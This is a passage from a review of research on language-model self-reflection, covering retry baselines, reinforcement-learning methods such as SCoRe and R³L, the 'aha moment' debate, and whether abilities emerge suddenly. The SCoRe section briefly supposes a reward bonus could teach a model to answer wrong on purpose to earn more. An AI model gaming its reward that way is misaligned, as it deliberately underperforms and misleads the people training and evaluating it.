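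Each model produced four questions per session. For those that failed, it wrote an explanation of the failure, some keywords and a set of instructions, and used each in a separate new attempt. In a fourth attempt, the prompt only asked for replacements. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%, averaged over the four kinds of attempt.

The resampling formula predicts a rise of about this size without any reflection. If a question has a 23% chance of being valid, two tries give 1 − 0.77², or 41%. The task had two versions. When the models invented questions from scratch, the share of valid questions rose from 17% to 28%, slightly below the predicted 31%. When they looked for existing trick questions from outside the test, it rose from 29% to 60%, well above the predicted 49%. Something more than chance may have helped in the second version, but that average includes the plain retry,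 so we can't assume it was reflection.

Reflecting with keywords or instructions was not reliably better than simply trying again. Explanations did best overall, but for six of the eight models their advantage over the other kinds of attempt was not statistically significant.

The models also kept making the same kinds of mistakes. Of the 120 initial failures the researchers had categorized, 97 (80.8%) were followed by another failure in the same category. In one case, o4-mini submitted a riddle about lily pads, incorrectly stating that it was not part of the test. The question failed for that reason, and after reflecting, the model submitted the same riddle with the same justification.

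That 80.8% overstates the models' tendency to repeat a fault. A few faults, especially copying, accounted for most of the failures, so many second attempts would have matched the first even if their faults had been drawn at random from the same mix. Among retries that failed again, Weatherhead and colleagues found that 85.4% repeated the original fault, compared with 74.7% expected by chance. The rate was 88.8% for plain retries and about 84 to 85% for the three kinds of reflection, but these differences weren't reliable either. The models were somewhat more likely than chance to repeat a fault, and writing about it made little difference.

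Other language models judged the questions, and a question failed if any of three judges objected. The judges agreed only moderately with human raters. The study also covers only one unusual task, with eight sessions per model, and all the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Finding an error without fixing it

A model might repeat a mistake because it didn't recognise it, or because it recognised it but couldn't fix it. Detection and correction rates were only weakly related across the three models in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*. GPT-3.5 detected far more of its errors than Claude 3 Haiku but corrected a slightly smaller share. Both models corrected fewer errors when the prompt included their own guesses about where the errors were.

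The paper concludes that such hints hurt all of its models, but its results table shows that the third model, from DeepSeek, corrected 5 of its 30 errors without a hint and 8 with one. Those numbers are too small to show that the hint helped, but they don't support the claim that it hurt. The experiment also never supplied the true location of an error, so it can't show what an accurate hint would do.

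Over three rounds of checking and solving again, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors and Claude 3 Haiku 61%. These totals are close to the 61% and 64% expected if each round had independently fixed errors at the single-round rates of 27% and 29%. The study didn't include a blind resampling group, so it can't show that the checking contributed anything.

The detection rates are also hard to interpret because the models judged only wrong solutions. A model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%, so GPT-3.5's high rate may partly reflect a tendency to call solutions incorrect. The overall rates, which cover three older models, don't show whether each model was more likely to fix the errors it had detected than the ones it had missed.

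## Can training make reflection more useful?

Most of the reflection experiments described so far used models as their developers released them. Researchers have also tried to train models to reflect better, usually by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and a program gives each attempt a numerical score called a reward. Training then adjusts the model's parameters to make text that led to high rewards more likely and text that led to low rewards less likely.

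The studies below mostly use or adapt a version called GRPO, which has the model attempt each problem several times and compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, they all get the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem. Reflection could help by turning some of the failures into successes.

### Rewarding only the reflection

Bensal and colleagues used their reflect-and-retry loop for training. If the second try succeeded, they rewarded only the tokens of the reflection, not those of the correct answer. They wanted the model to learn how to reflect rather than how to do one particular task.

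Before training, Qwen2.5-1.5B solved 6.0% of Countdown puzzles on the first try and 10.2% within two tries, so the retry fixed about 4.5% of first-try failures (4.2 out of 94). After training, the model solved 34.9% on the first try and 45.0% within two, and the retry fixed about 15.5% of failures. The table gives the same calculation for all six models trained on Countdown.

| Model | First try, before training | Fix rate, before | First try, after training | Fix rate, after |
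|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 6.0% | 4.5% | 34.9% | 15.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 18.8% | 12.6% | 33.9% | 20.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.7% | 9.2% | 41.6% | 14.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 2.5% | 8.8% | 9.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.1% | 0.9% | 8.8% | 5.5% |
| Palmyra 1.7B | 26.8% | 6.8% | 33.3% | 7.9% |

In a second task, models had to choose the right software tool for a request and fill in its settings. The fix rate rose for all four models reported. It went from 8.9% to 18.3% for Qwen2-7B, but only from 5.1% to 6.6% for Phi-3.5-mini.

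These figures don't show that the reflections got better, because the study has no group that retried without reflecting. A model that has become better at Countdown will also do better when it simply tries again. On average, retrying without reflection would fix up to 6.0% of Qwen2.5-1.5B's failures before training and up to 34.9% after, depending on how much the puzzles vary in difficulty. On another task, repairing real Python programs, plain retries fixed 29.8% of failed attempts in *What Does a Repair Agent Gain from Remembering Its Failure?* (2026).

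### Why first tries improved too

Training raised the six models' accuracy within two tries by 16 points on average. About 12 of those points came from higher accuracy on the first try, before the model had written any reflection.

Training that rewards only reflections can still change a model's answers, because the same parameters produce both. A reflection can also contain a solution. The model is prompted for a short explanation that will help next time, and if it works out the right equation while writing one, it will very probably succeed on the retry and earn the reward. To that extent, rewarding reflections indirectly rewards solutions. However, Bensal and colleagues found that reflections became shorter and more general with training, which leaves less room to work out a solution.

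In the researchers' tests on other tasks, scores on the GSM8K and MATH problem sets hardly changed for most models, and Qwen2.5-7B lost about two points on each after training on Countdown. These results don't support the researchers' suggestion that the training improved the models' reasoning in general. The models seem to have become better at solving the kind of problem they practised, and perhaps at diagnosing failures on it.

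The errors on first tries suggest what the models learned. The share of Qwen2.5-1.5B's equations that used the wrong numbers fell from 73.7% to 34.3%, while the share that missed the target rose from 14.4% to 30.2%. Much of its progress may therefore have come from learning which numbers a puzzle allows, and a model that has learned that rule doesn't need to diagnose anything to follow it. Qwen2.5-7B changed in the opposite way. It almost stopped missing the target but used the wrong numbers more often (55.6% of first tries, up from 39.1%).

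Bensal and colleagues also didn't compare their method with ordinary training that rewards right answers. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *R³L*, using three Qwen models on nine benchmarks. Rewarding reflections beat ordinary training (GRPO) in 16 of the 27 comparisons. It did better on seven of the nine benchmarks with the smallest model but on only three with the 7B model, which scored 76.5% on GSM8K after training that rewarded reflections and 84.6% after ordinary training. Shi and colleagues were testing a rival method of their own and may not have tuned this one as carefully. Still, there is no clear sign that rewarding reflections works better than rewarding answers.

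### Learning to revise without a verdict

Bensal and colleagues' models were always told that they had failed. In an earlier Google DeepMind project, *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) tried the harder task of training Gemini models to review their own answers without being told whether those answers were right. The training program had the correct answers, but the model had no access to them in the final test.

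One way to train a model to correct itself is to collect cases where a revision fixed a mistake and have the model imitate them. One problem Kumar and colleagues found with this approach is that training changes which mistakes the model makes. As training went on, the model got better at correcting a fixed set of old mistakes but worse at correcting its new ones.

The second problem, which they call behaviour collapse, is that the model learned to give its best answer first and then keep it. One version scored 55.0% both before and after revision, without correcting any wrong answers or spoiling any right ones. Ordinary reinforcement learning over two attempts led to a similar result. On the training problems, a model can earn full reward either by learning to fix its mistakes or by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

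Their method, SCoRe, has two stages designed to prevent this collapse:

1. The training rewards only the second answer and keeps the first close to what the original model would have written. The model can't earn more by improving its first answer, so it has to learn to revise.
2. The training rewards both answers and adds a bonus of α(*r*₂ − *r*₁) to the second, where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Fixing a mistake earns a bonus of α, breaking a right answer costs α, and repeating the same result earns no bonus.

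If α is greater than 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α in total, more than the 2 for being right both times. The bonus could therefore teach a model to get its first answer wrong on purpose. This doesn't seem to have happened on MATH, where first-answer accuracy was 60.0% with or without the bonus.

The table shows results for Gemini 1.5 Flash on MATH and Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval, a set of programming tasks. The paper gives fixes and breaks as shares of all problems, and the rates here are calculated from those shares.

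| Task | First answer | Fix rate | Break rate | After revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before training | 52.6% | 9.7% | 30.0% | 41.4% |
| MATH, after SCoRe | 60.0% | 14.5% | 2.3% | 64.4% |
| HumanEval, before training | 53.7% | 17.1% | 9.1% | 56.7% |
| HumanEval, after SCoRe | 52.4% | 31.9% | 5.7% | 64.6% |

On MATH, revision lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Nearly all of this 15.6-point improvement came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and only 1.2 points came from fixing more wrong answers. The model had not simply become reluctant to change its answers, since it would then have fixed fewer wrong ones. On HumanEval, by contrast, the rate at which it fixed wrong answers nearly doubled, so training improved its ability to fix them.

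Kumar and colleagues also trained the model on MATH in the ordinary way, rewarding a single answer, and it scored 61.8%. The model trained to revise scored only 2.6 points higher, and it had to answer every problem twice. But revision was a good use of the extra computation. When the model generated 32 independent solutions per problem, a majority vote raised accuracy by 7.4 points. When half of the 32 were revisions of the other half, voting raised it by 10.5 points.

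### Using reflection to produce training examples

In both of these methods, the trained model can go on reflecting after training. Shi and colleagues use reflection to create better training examples, and the finished model then works without it. Their method, also called R³L, has four steps:

1. The model attempts a task.
2. It writes a diagnosis that includes the cause of any failure, advice, and the step where things first went wrong.
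3. It starts again from that step with the advice in its prompt.
4. Software joins the original beginning to the new ending and deletes the advice. The model trains on the result, so it learns to take the better route unprompted.

In one task, the model had to find a keychain in a simulated house and put it in a dresser. It spent 25 steps going back to places it had already searched and never looked at the armchair where the keychain was. After identifying its unsystematic search as the problem, it started over, found the keychain on the fourth step, and finished in eight.

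Retries helped far more on some tasks than on others. The table shows how often a retry earned a higher reward than the attempt it replaced, averaged over training.

| Task | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household chores in a text-based world) | 64.7% | 12.8% | 73.9% |
| WebShop (buying products on a simulated website) | 23.7% | 31.6% | 36.5% |
| ScienceWorld (long science tasks in a text-based world) | 13.5% | 9.2% | 19.6% |
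| DAPO (maths problems) | 16.4% | 10.3% | 27.1% |

Shi and colleagues attribute the differences to the kinds of error involved. In ALFWorld, a failure usually comes from a specific wrong action, which is easy to name and avoid. In WebShop, the model has to search and compare products, so improvements come in small steps. This explanation fits the results for the Qwen models, but Llama did much better on WebShop than on ALFWorld, so the gains must depend on the model as well as the task.

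A diagnosis also seems more useful when it identifies the right step. Late in training, Qwen2.5-7B's retries in ALFWorld succeeded 85% of the time when the model had located the failure correctly and 43% when it had not. Shi and colleagues take this as evidence that locating the error causes the success. But a mistake that is easy to locate may also be easy to fix, which would produce the same pattern. A better test would use the same failures and randomly assign retries to start from the right step or a wrong one.

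The R³L paper tests what each part of the method contributes by training versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B with parts removed. Without reflection and retries, accuracy on GSM8K fell from 72.1% to 56.2%. Both versions made the same total number of training attempts, so guided retries were more useful than extra ordinary attempts. On ALFWorld, the full method scored 92.8%. The paper reports 89.4% in one place and 80.7% in another for what looks like nearly the same version without reflection, so the size of the benefit there is unclear.

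The reported tests remove the written diagnosis, the restart from a chosen step and the retry together. A model might do nearly as well if it restarted from the same step without advice, since it would keep a sound beginning and get another chance at the rest. With the total number of attempts fixed, ALFWorld accuracy fell with more rounds of reflection, to 91.3% with two retries in a row and 89.6% with four.

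### The "aha moment"

Models can also reflect in the middle of a chain of thought, with phrases such as "wait, let me check". In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this behaviour had appeared in its model R1-Zero during reinforcement learning. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how DeepSeek started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and rewarded it for correct answers in the required format. As training went on, the model's answers grew longer and more accurate, and it began to reconsider what it had written, which DeepSeek called an "aha moment".

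The report attracted a lot of interest because nobody had rewarded the model for reflecting. The model seemed to have learned to reflect because reflection helped. But if the base model already wrote such phrases, reinforcement learning may only have made them more common.

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, on 500 MATH problems. The base model already produced phrases such as "Aha", "wait" and "verify the problem". R1-Zero produced more of them, but its reflective answers weren't necessarily more accurate.

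Reflective phrases are also a poor guide to whether a model corrects itself. *Understanding Aha Moments* (2025) describes an attempt by Xie and colleagues to reproduce DeepSeek's training. Their model corrected itself in complex ways without using exclamations like "Wait, wait".

The dispute continued in 2026 with *Inherited, Not Invented*, which traces where the word "wait" enters a model's training. It cites Gandhi and colleagues, among others, who found that reflection was latent in Qwen2.5 before any reinforcement learning. It also cites Tang and colleagues, who reported that self-verification emerged during the training of a model with about a trillion parameters. Their report doesn't give the base model's rate of reflective phrases, so it can't show how much of this behavior was new.

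Reinforcement learning can only reward text that the model writes at least occasionally, so its results depend on the model's existing habits. If a model never checks its work, training has no successful checks to reward. *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) applied this kind of training to a range of base models and found a similar limit for problem difficulty. Training failed when the problems were too far beyond what the base model could already explore.

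### How often a second look changes the answer

In *First Try Matters*, Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025) measured what reflection achieves in models that do it routinely. They collected 3,427 chains of thought from each of eight reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-20b, on five sets of maths problems. They used another language model to mark every point where a chain reached a possible answer, and counted everything after the first such point as reflection.

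Over 90% of reflections confirmed the answer the model already had. In most cases, fewer than 2% changed a wrong answer to a right one. Reflections took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points. The models also reflected more on easy problems than on hard ones.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is, because reflection can't improve an answer that is already right. If 75% of first answers are right, a gain of 2.5 points means that reflection corrected a tenth of the errors, after subtracting any it introduced. Kang and colleagues also leave out corrections made before the first answer, which they count as part of the first try, although a model that corrects a wrong sign halfway through a calculation is reflecting in the ordinary sense.

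The researchers then tested whether training on examples of reflection helps. They cut chains of thought off after the first possible answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth, and trained two models on each version, keeping the number of training tokens the same. Models trained on the longest chains scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the shortest. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that gain, and reflection accounted for 0.3.

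This resembles the improvement in first tries on Countdown. Kang and colleagues suggest that long chains show a model several ways to solve the same problem. But their choice of examples may explain why the models didn't learn to correct themselves. They kept only chains in which the right answer came up more than six times, so the examples probably contained many confirmations and few corrections.

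If reflection mostly confirms an answer the model has already reached, a system could save time by stopping it early. Kang and colleagues stopped it after a few plausible answers had appeared, which reduced token use by 24.5% and accuracy by up to 2.9%. That loss is about as large as the entire accuracy gain they measured from reflection, so some of the text they cut had been improving accuracy.

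### Forcing a model to reflect

Another way to get more reflection is to insert reflective phrases into a model's answer. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *EDGE-GRPO*, took wrong answers from eight small maths models, added a phrase such as "Wait!" or "Something is wrong here" to the end of each, and had the model continue from there.

For six of the eight models, this corrected fewer than 5% of the wrong answers, averaged over four phrases at the lowest randomness setting. The best, a 7B model trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, corrected about 12% with its best phrase and setting. Every answer in the test was wrong, so "Something is wrong here" in effect gave the model a correct verdict, but it didn't consistently work better than "Wait!". The test didn't compare the phrases with plain retries. It also left out right answers, so it doesn't measure how many of those the phrases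 would have made wrong.

Zhang and colleagues also studied unprompted reflection, which they identified by phrases such as "double-check". In most models, answers with these phrases were much less accurate than answers without them. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy was 13.5% with them and 29.4% without. Models may be more likely to double-check when a problem is hard, so we can't conclude from this gap that reflecting did harm.

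Training can make reflective phrases more common without improving accuracy much. In one comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 1,000 long chains of thought, some of which contained reflection. Before training, the model was right in 10.0% of answers with reflective phrases and 26.0% of those without. Afterwards, it was right in about 27 to 28% of both, and they conclude that its reflection had improved. But the published averages imply that the share of answers with reflective phrases rose from about 2% to nearly half, while overall accuracy rose by only 1.9 points. The gap may have closed mainly because the model now used these phrases on all kinds of problems.

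Forced reflection didn't add much to reinforcement learning either. Zhang and colleagues added it to GRPO for two models and two sets of training problems. Accuracy rose by 1 to 2 points in three of the four cases and fell by 7 in the other. In a later version, they replaced some of the reflection prompts with the correct answer or a complete solution, which raised accuracy by 2 to 8 points in all four cases. When a model fails every attempt at a problem, a supplied solution guarantees GRPO a success to learn from, while reflection seldom produces one.

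### What makes a second look useful

The phrase "wait, let me check" can introduce very different kinds of text. In the 76 puzzle, a model that checks 4 × (23 − 4) by repeating the calculation will get 76 again and confirm an answer that breaks the rules. If it instead compares the numbers in its equation with those in the puzzle, it will find that 73 is missing. The second check can catch the mistake because it tests something the first attempt did not.

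A model can also change its calculations without changing the idea behind them. Shi and colleagues describe a problem that required counting things with one property or another "but not both". The model ignored "but not both" on its first attempt. On its second, it adjusted the arithmetic but kept the misreading. Counting reflective phrases, or even changed answers, would not distinguish this from a real change of strategy.

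Researchers can measure the effect of a reflection by stopping a chain of thought just before it, making the model answer, and comparing that answer with the one it gives after reflecting. As with retries, they also need a baseline, which here is the same amount of further reasoning without a prompt to reflect. Kang and colleagues recorded the answers before and after each reflection, but without this baseline. The bonus in SCoRe applies the same idea to training, since the model earns it only when its answer changes from wrong to right, regardless of what it writes in between.

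## Why can these abilities seem to appear suddenly?

In several of the experiments described so far, a self-description or a second look did nothing for one model but helped a larger or newer one. GPT-4o, for instance, reported its decision weights less accurately than people do, while GPT-5 did so at least as accurately. A change like this can look sudden, but it may result from gradual improvement. In that case, researchers could have predicted it by measuring the right thing.

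### The dispute over emergence

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Performance stays close to guessing until models reach a certain size, then climbs steeply, so extrapolating from the smaller models would not predict the climb. Three-digit addition is a standard example. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025), cites figures from Ganguli and colleagues in which a model with 6 billion parameters got 1% of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

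In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued that many such jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Accuracy gives no credit for a nearly correct sum. When they rescored arithmetic by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, the improvement looked much smoother. According to *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025), they called emergence a possible "mirage" but allowed for some genuine discontinuities. Their argument is mainly about predictability. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) explains that they thought a continuous measure can make the same behaviour predictable, but did not object to accuracy as a measure.

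Berti and colleagues raise several objections. One is that a model that answers 2724 to 4237 + 5487 is only one token away from the correct answer, 9724, but wrong by 7,000. This is a good reason not to measure skill at addition by counting wrong tokens. It matters less if we only want to know whether anything was improving before the jump, because a model that gets three digits out of four right has learned something. A stronger objection is that performance on some tasks, such as translation from French to English, jumps even on measures that give partial credit.

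Du and colleagues found more evidence of this kind in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They followed three models through training and recorded their loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, performance stayed near chance until the loss fell below a certain level. The turning point remained when they replaced accuracy with the probability the model gave to the right choice.

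By contrast, Berti and colleagues describe a study in which Sun and Wang examined several thousand publicly ranked models and found no sharp transition on any of twelve benchmarks. This doesn't rule out jumps within a model family, because pooling models from many developers could blur jumps that happen at a different size in each family.

Both sides could be right about different tasks. At least five processes can make a measured ability increase suddenly, and they produce different patterns in the data.

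### All-or-nothing scoring

Suppose a task takes ten steps, all of which have to be right. A model that gets each step right 80% of the time, independently, completes the task 11% of the time (0.80¹⁰). At 90% per step it succeeds 35% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 90% of the time. Accuracy per step rises by 10 percentage points and then by 9, while success on the whole task rises by 24 and then by 55.

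The addition figures fit this pattern. If every sum has a three-digit answer and the model gets each digit right independently, overall accuracies of 1%, 8% and 80% correspond to about 22%, 43% and 93% per digit. Accuracy on whole sums rises about three times as much per doubling in model size between the two larger models as between the two smaller ones, while accuracy per digit rises somewhat less between the larger two than between the smaller two. In practice the digits aren't independent and some answers have four digits, but the calculation shows how steady progress can look like a late jump.

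If the scoring method causes the apparent jumps, accuracy should jump later and more steeply on long tasks than on short ones as models grow, and partial-credit scores should improve before the jump. Researchers can test this by rescoring the same answers step by step and by varying the number of steps. Wei and colleagues ran a version of this test on six tasks and found that, even among small models with near-random accuracy, larger ones gave the right answers more probability.

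Wei and colleagues also pointed out that scoring doesn't fully explain the jumps, because some occur on classification tasks, where the model makes a single choice. But most retry experiments score only the final answer, so on Countdown, a model that goes from two wrong numbers to one after reflecting still gets no credit.

### Noticing, locating and repairing

To correct itself deliberately, a model has to notice that something is wrong, find the error and repair it. If it succeeds at each stage half the time, it completes all three about 13% of the time. If its success rate at each stage rises to 70%, the overall rate rises to 34%, and at 90% it reaches 73%.

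Noticing, locating and repairing an error are different skills, so they may improve at different times. A model that notices 90% of its errors and locates 90% of those, but can repair only 10% of the errors it locates, corrects 8% of its errors overall. If it later becomes able to repair 80% of the errors it locates, it corrects 65% overall. Someone who saw only the final answers might conclude that self-correction had just appeared, even though the model could already notice and locate most of its errors.

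We would then expect performance on the individual stages to improve before overall performance does. Researchers can check this by measuring each stage on the same errors, or by doing one stage for the model. If a small model corrects itself well once it is told where the error is, then trouble locating errors was limiting it.

A model can correct an error it hasn't noticed, because a second attempt can succeed by luck or by taking another route. The multiplication leaves this out. Claude 3 Haiku, for example, corrected more errors than it detected. If a fresh attempt fixed a fifth of the errors that the three stages miss, the totals would become 30%, 47% and 78%, which is a smaller rise than from 13% to 73%.

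### The point where revision starts to help

Revision raises accuracy only when a model's fix rate is high enough relative to its break rate. So as both rates improve smoothly, revision can go from lowering accuracy to raising it. The figures below are made up and describe four models that each start with 80% of their answers right.

| Fix rate | Break rate | Accuracy after revision | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
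| 10% | 8% | 75.6% | −4.4 points |
| 20% | 6% | 79.2% | −0.8 points |
| 30% | 4% | 82.8% | +2.8 points |
| 40% | 2% | 86.4% | +6.4 points |

Each model does 3.6 points better than the one before, so the improvement is steady. But if we ask only whether revision helps, the answer changes from no to yes between the second model and the third. Engineers who add a review step only when it helps would add it with the third model, and users would see a new behaviour.

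Wei and colleagues count a technique as emergent if it does nothing for small models, or harms them, and helps large ones. A smooth crossing like the one in the table would count as emergent. One of their examples is fine-tuning on tasks phrased as instructions, which hurt models of 8 billion parameters or fewer and helped only at about 100 billion. Other researchers soon got the same behaviour from smaller models with a different design, so the size at which a technique starts to help isn't fixed.

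They also list having a model judge its own answer, as Kadavath and colleagues did, as an ability that emerged at 52 billion parameters. At that size, it began to outperform an older method, which estimates a model's confidence from the probabilities it gives to the answer options. This could happen even if both methods had been improving steadily.

To find out whether a crossing explains a sudden benefit, researchers would need to publish the net effect and the fix and break rates for each model size, all measured on the same problems. They would also need to account for first-try accuracy, because the break-even ratio rises with it.

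### Luck in training

Training starts from random parameter values and presents the data in a random order. A number called the seed determines both. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained the same small models many times with different seeds and found that some abilities were present in only some runs.

In one experiment, researchers trained models on sums with numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds for each model size. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could handle the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the average result and the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

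Suppose every training run scores either 0% or 90%, and the chance of scoring 90% is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. The average score rises evenly, from 18% to 36%, 54% and 72%. But a developer who trains one model at each size might see 0%, 0%, 90% and 90%, and conclude that the ability appeared suddenly.

The runs still formed two clusters when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the model's loss on the token it predicted worst in each answer, so all-or-nothing scoring did not create the clusters. They conclude that a single model either learns the skill or fails to, while the probability of learning it changes continuously. Models also had to reach a minimum size. Those with only one layer never managed the longer sums, and successful runs first appeared abruptly, at sizes where most runs still failed.

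Training large models hundreds of times would cost too much, so the researchers imitated it with Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced its last attention layer and output layer with random values, then trained 80 copies on news text mixed with MMLU questions. With 5% MMLU questions in the mix, nearly all copies scored close to zero. With 10%, one group stayed near zero and another reached at least 25%, the score expected from random guessing. With more than 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. The larger Qwen2.5-1.5B had no group near zero at the 10% mix.

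The failing copies hadn't learned to give a valid multiple-choice answer, so this experiment is mostly about learning a format. None of the experiments involved reflection, and all the models were small, but they show why one training run per model size is weak evidence of a threshold. A better test is to repeat the training with several seeds and see how much the results vary. None of these studies has done this for reflection on the scale that Zhao and colleagues did. For example, the checkpoints in *Inherited, Not Invented* come from one training run per series.

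### Gaps between releases and changes of set-up

Most people see a model only when its developer releases it, and months of training can separate one release from the next. OLMo-3 is an exception because its developers published checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. *Inherited, Not Invented* reports that the 7B version wrote "wait" 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens at the end of its first training stage. After the next stage, which included written reasoning, the rate was 4.03, and the model's score on 500 MATH problems had risen from 0.1% to 35.7%. The likely cause of the increase in reflective language is the change in training data, but anyone who compared only the models before and after that stage would see the language appear suddenly.

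Results from other models were similar. The researchers examined 18 models trained by reinforcement learning from base models that did not use the word "wait". Accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, but the word remained nearly absent in 17 of them. When 14 models were instead fine-tuned from such bases on written reasoning, 13 began using it. A developer who switched from reinforcement learning to this kind of fine-tuning could therefore release a model that suddenly seems reflective.

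Changing the sampling temperature can have a similar effect without any training. After reinforcement learning, one OLMo-3 model wrote "wait" about 13 times per 1,000 tokens at a temperature of 1.0 and 76.5 times at 0.6. The measured change also depends on the judge. In a sample of 60 sentences, human experts found that the rate of real revisions rose from 1.3% to 15.9% over that training, whereas one language model's judgments of the same sentences showed it falling from 26.0% to 12.9%.

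If a sudden jump in ability comes from gaps between the models tested or from differences in how they were tested, it should shrink when researchers test intermediate checkpoints and run the old and new models in the same harness with the same prompts and settings.

### Reflection before reinforcement learning

These explanations can be compared with measurements of reflection taken throughout training. In *Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025), researchers at the company Essential AI tested 40 checkpoints of OLMo-2 models with 7, 13 and 32 billion parameters. The checkpoints came from pre-training, the long initial stage in which a model learns to predict text, before any reinforcement learning. The main test worked as follows:

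1. Take a question and a correct chain of thought for it.
2. Have a stronger model plant small errors in the chain, so that it leads to a wrong answer.
3. Give the question and the faulty chain to a checkpoint, followed by the word "Wait,".
4. Record whether the checkpoint reaches the right answer anyway, and whether its text points out an error.

A 7B checkpoint trained on only 198 billion tokens continued one faulty chain of reasoning with "we forgot the cow!" and then answered 8. Across six question sets, the model recovered from at least one planted error in 231 of the 240 combinations of checkpoint and question set. This is an easy standard to meet, because every set contained at least 605 faulty chains.

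A second version used the model's own failed attempts instead of planted errors. For each model size, the researchers kept only questions that every checkpoint had got wrong, so that all checkpoints faced the same ones. The models recovered at least once in 154 of the 240 combinations. In one programming task, the model had to find the input that made a function return two words in a given order. The function reversed the words, but the model at first repeated the output as its answer. After "Wait,", it wrote that it thought this answer was wrong, and then it swapped the words.

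The table shows how closely two measures followed the logarithm of the computing power used for pre-training. A correlation of 1 would mean a perfect straight line.

| Question set | Planted errors: pointing out an error | Planted errors: right answer | Own errors: pointing out an error | Own errors: right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.44 |
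| CruxEval (find a program's input) | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.69 |
| CruxEval (find a program's output) | 0.78 | 0.72 | 0.49 | 0.38 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.26 |
| GSM8K-Platinum (corrected version) | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.32 |
| TriviaQA (factual questions) | 0.49 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.09 |

The paper describes the growth as steady, but these correlations alone can't establish that. A sudden step halfway along an evenly spaced series would have a correlation of about 0.87 with a straight line, higher than nearly all the values in the table. The evidence for gradual growth comes from the plotted results for each checkpoint.

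The models increasingly wrote that something was wrong when they had made an error, but on most question sets they did not become much better at correcting it. The researchers report that, on the task of finding a program's input, checkpoints began to point out their errors well before they learned to correct them, and suggest that reflection naturally develops before correction. We would expect this if noticing errors and correcting them are separate stages and correction is slower to develop.

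However, a simpler possibility is that the models learned to express doubt after "Wait," without getting better at noticing errors. Every chain of thought in these tests was wrong, so the two would look the same, and the study can't show how often the models would have doubted a correct chain. The study also left out any question that a later checkpoint could solve on its first try, which lowers the measured growth in correction.

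*Inherited, Not Invented* includes the missing comparison, though for a different model and a later stage of training. The researchers gave OLMo-3 pairs of partial solutions, identical except for one arithmetic error, and checked whether it wrote "wait" within the next two sentences. Before reinforcement learning, it did so for 47.1% of the solutions with an error and 19.9% of those without. Afterwards, the rates were 73.7% and 25.4%. The model had become more likely to write "wait" in both cases, but also better at distinguishing between them (d′ rose from 0.77 to 1.29). The test didn't measure whether it corrected the errors.

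Other studies of reinforcement learning also found gradual change. *Logic-RL* (2025) tracked reflective words over the first 1,800 training steps and found no sudden jumps. Some complex behaviour, including reflection, was visible by step 10. *SRPO* (2025) found little checking early in training and a gradual increase later. Both studies counted words or patterns in the text, which is weaker evidence than counting corrected errors.

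### What the word "Wait," adds

The Essential AI researchers also gave checkpoints the faulty chains from GSM8K-Platinum with no added words, with "Wait,", or with "Wait, I made a mistake". Accuracy was lowest with no added words and highest with "Wait, I made a mistake". When a model given only "Wait," went on to point out an error, it did about as well as with "Wait, I made a mistake". When it didn't, it did about as well as with no added words.

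The researchers express this as a weighted average. If *e* is the share of cases in which the model points out an error, then

accuracy with "Wait," = *e* × (accuracy with the admission) + (1 − *e*) × (accuracy with nothing added)

where the last term counts only right answers reached without pointing out an error. Suppose the two accuracies are 60% and 20%. A checkpoint that points out an error in 30% of cases would score 32%, and one that does so in 80% of cases would score 52%. Most of the growth could then come from the model taking the hint more often, while its skill at repairing errors stays the same.

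The experiment shows that the added words matter, because the rest of the prompt was the same. The researchers also see the result as proof that explicit reflection causes the improvement, but they didn't control when the model pointed out an error. It may have done so when the errors were most obvious, and those are probably also the easiest to fix.

A model that responds well to "Wait," doesn't necessarily write it unprompted. *Inherited, Not Invented* found that the finished OLMo-2 7B base model wrote the word only 0.16 times per 1,000 tokens, and models trained further from it never wrote it. An ability can therefore be present long before a new prompt or a new kind of training makes it visible.

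### An untested threshold

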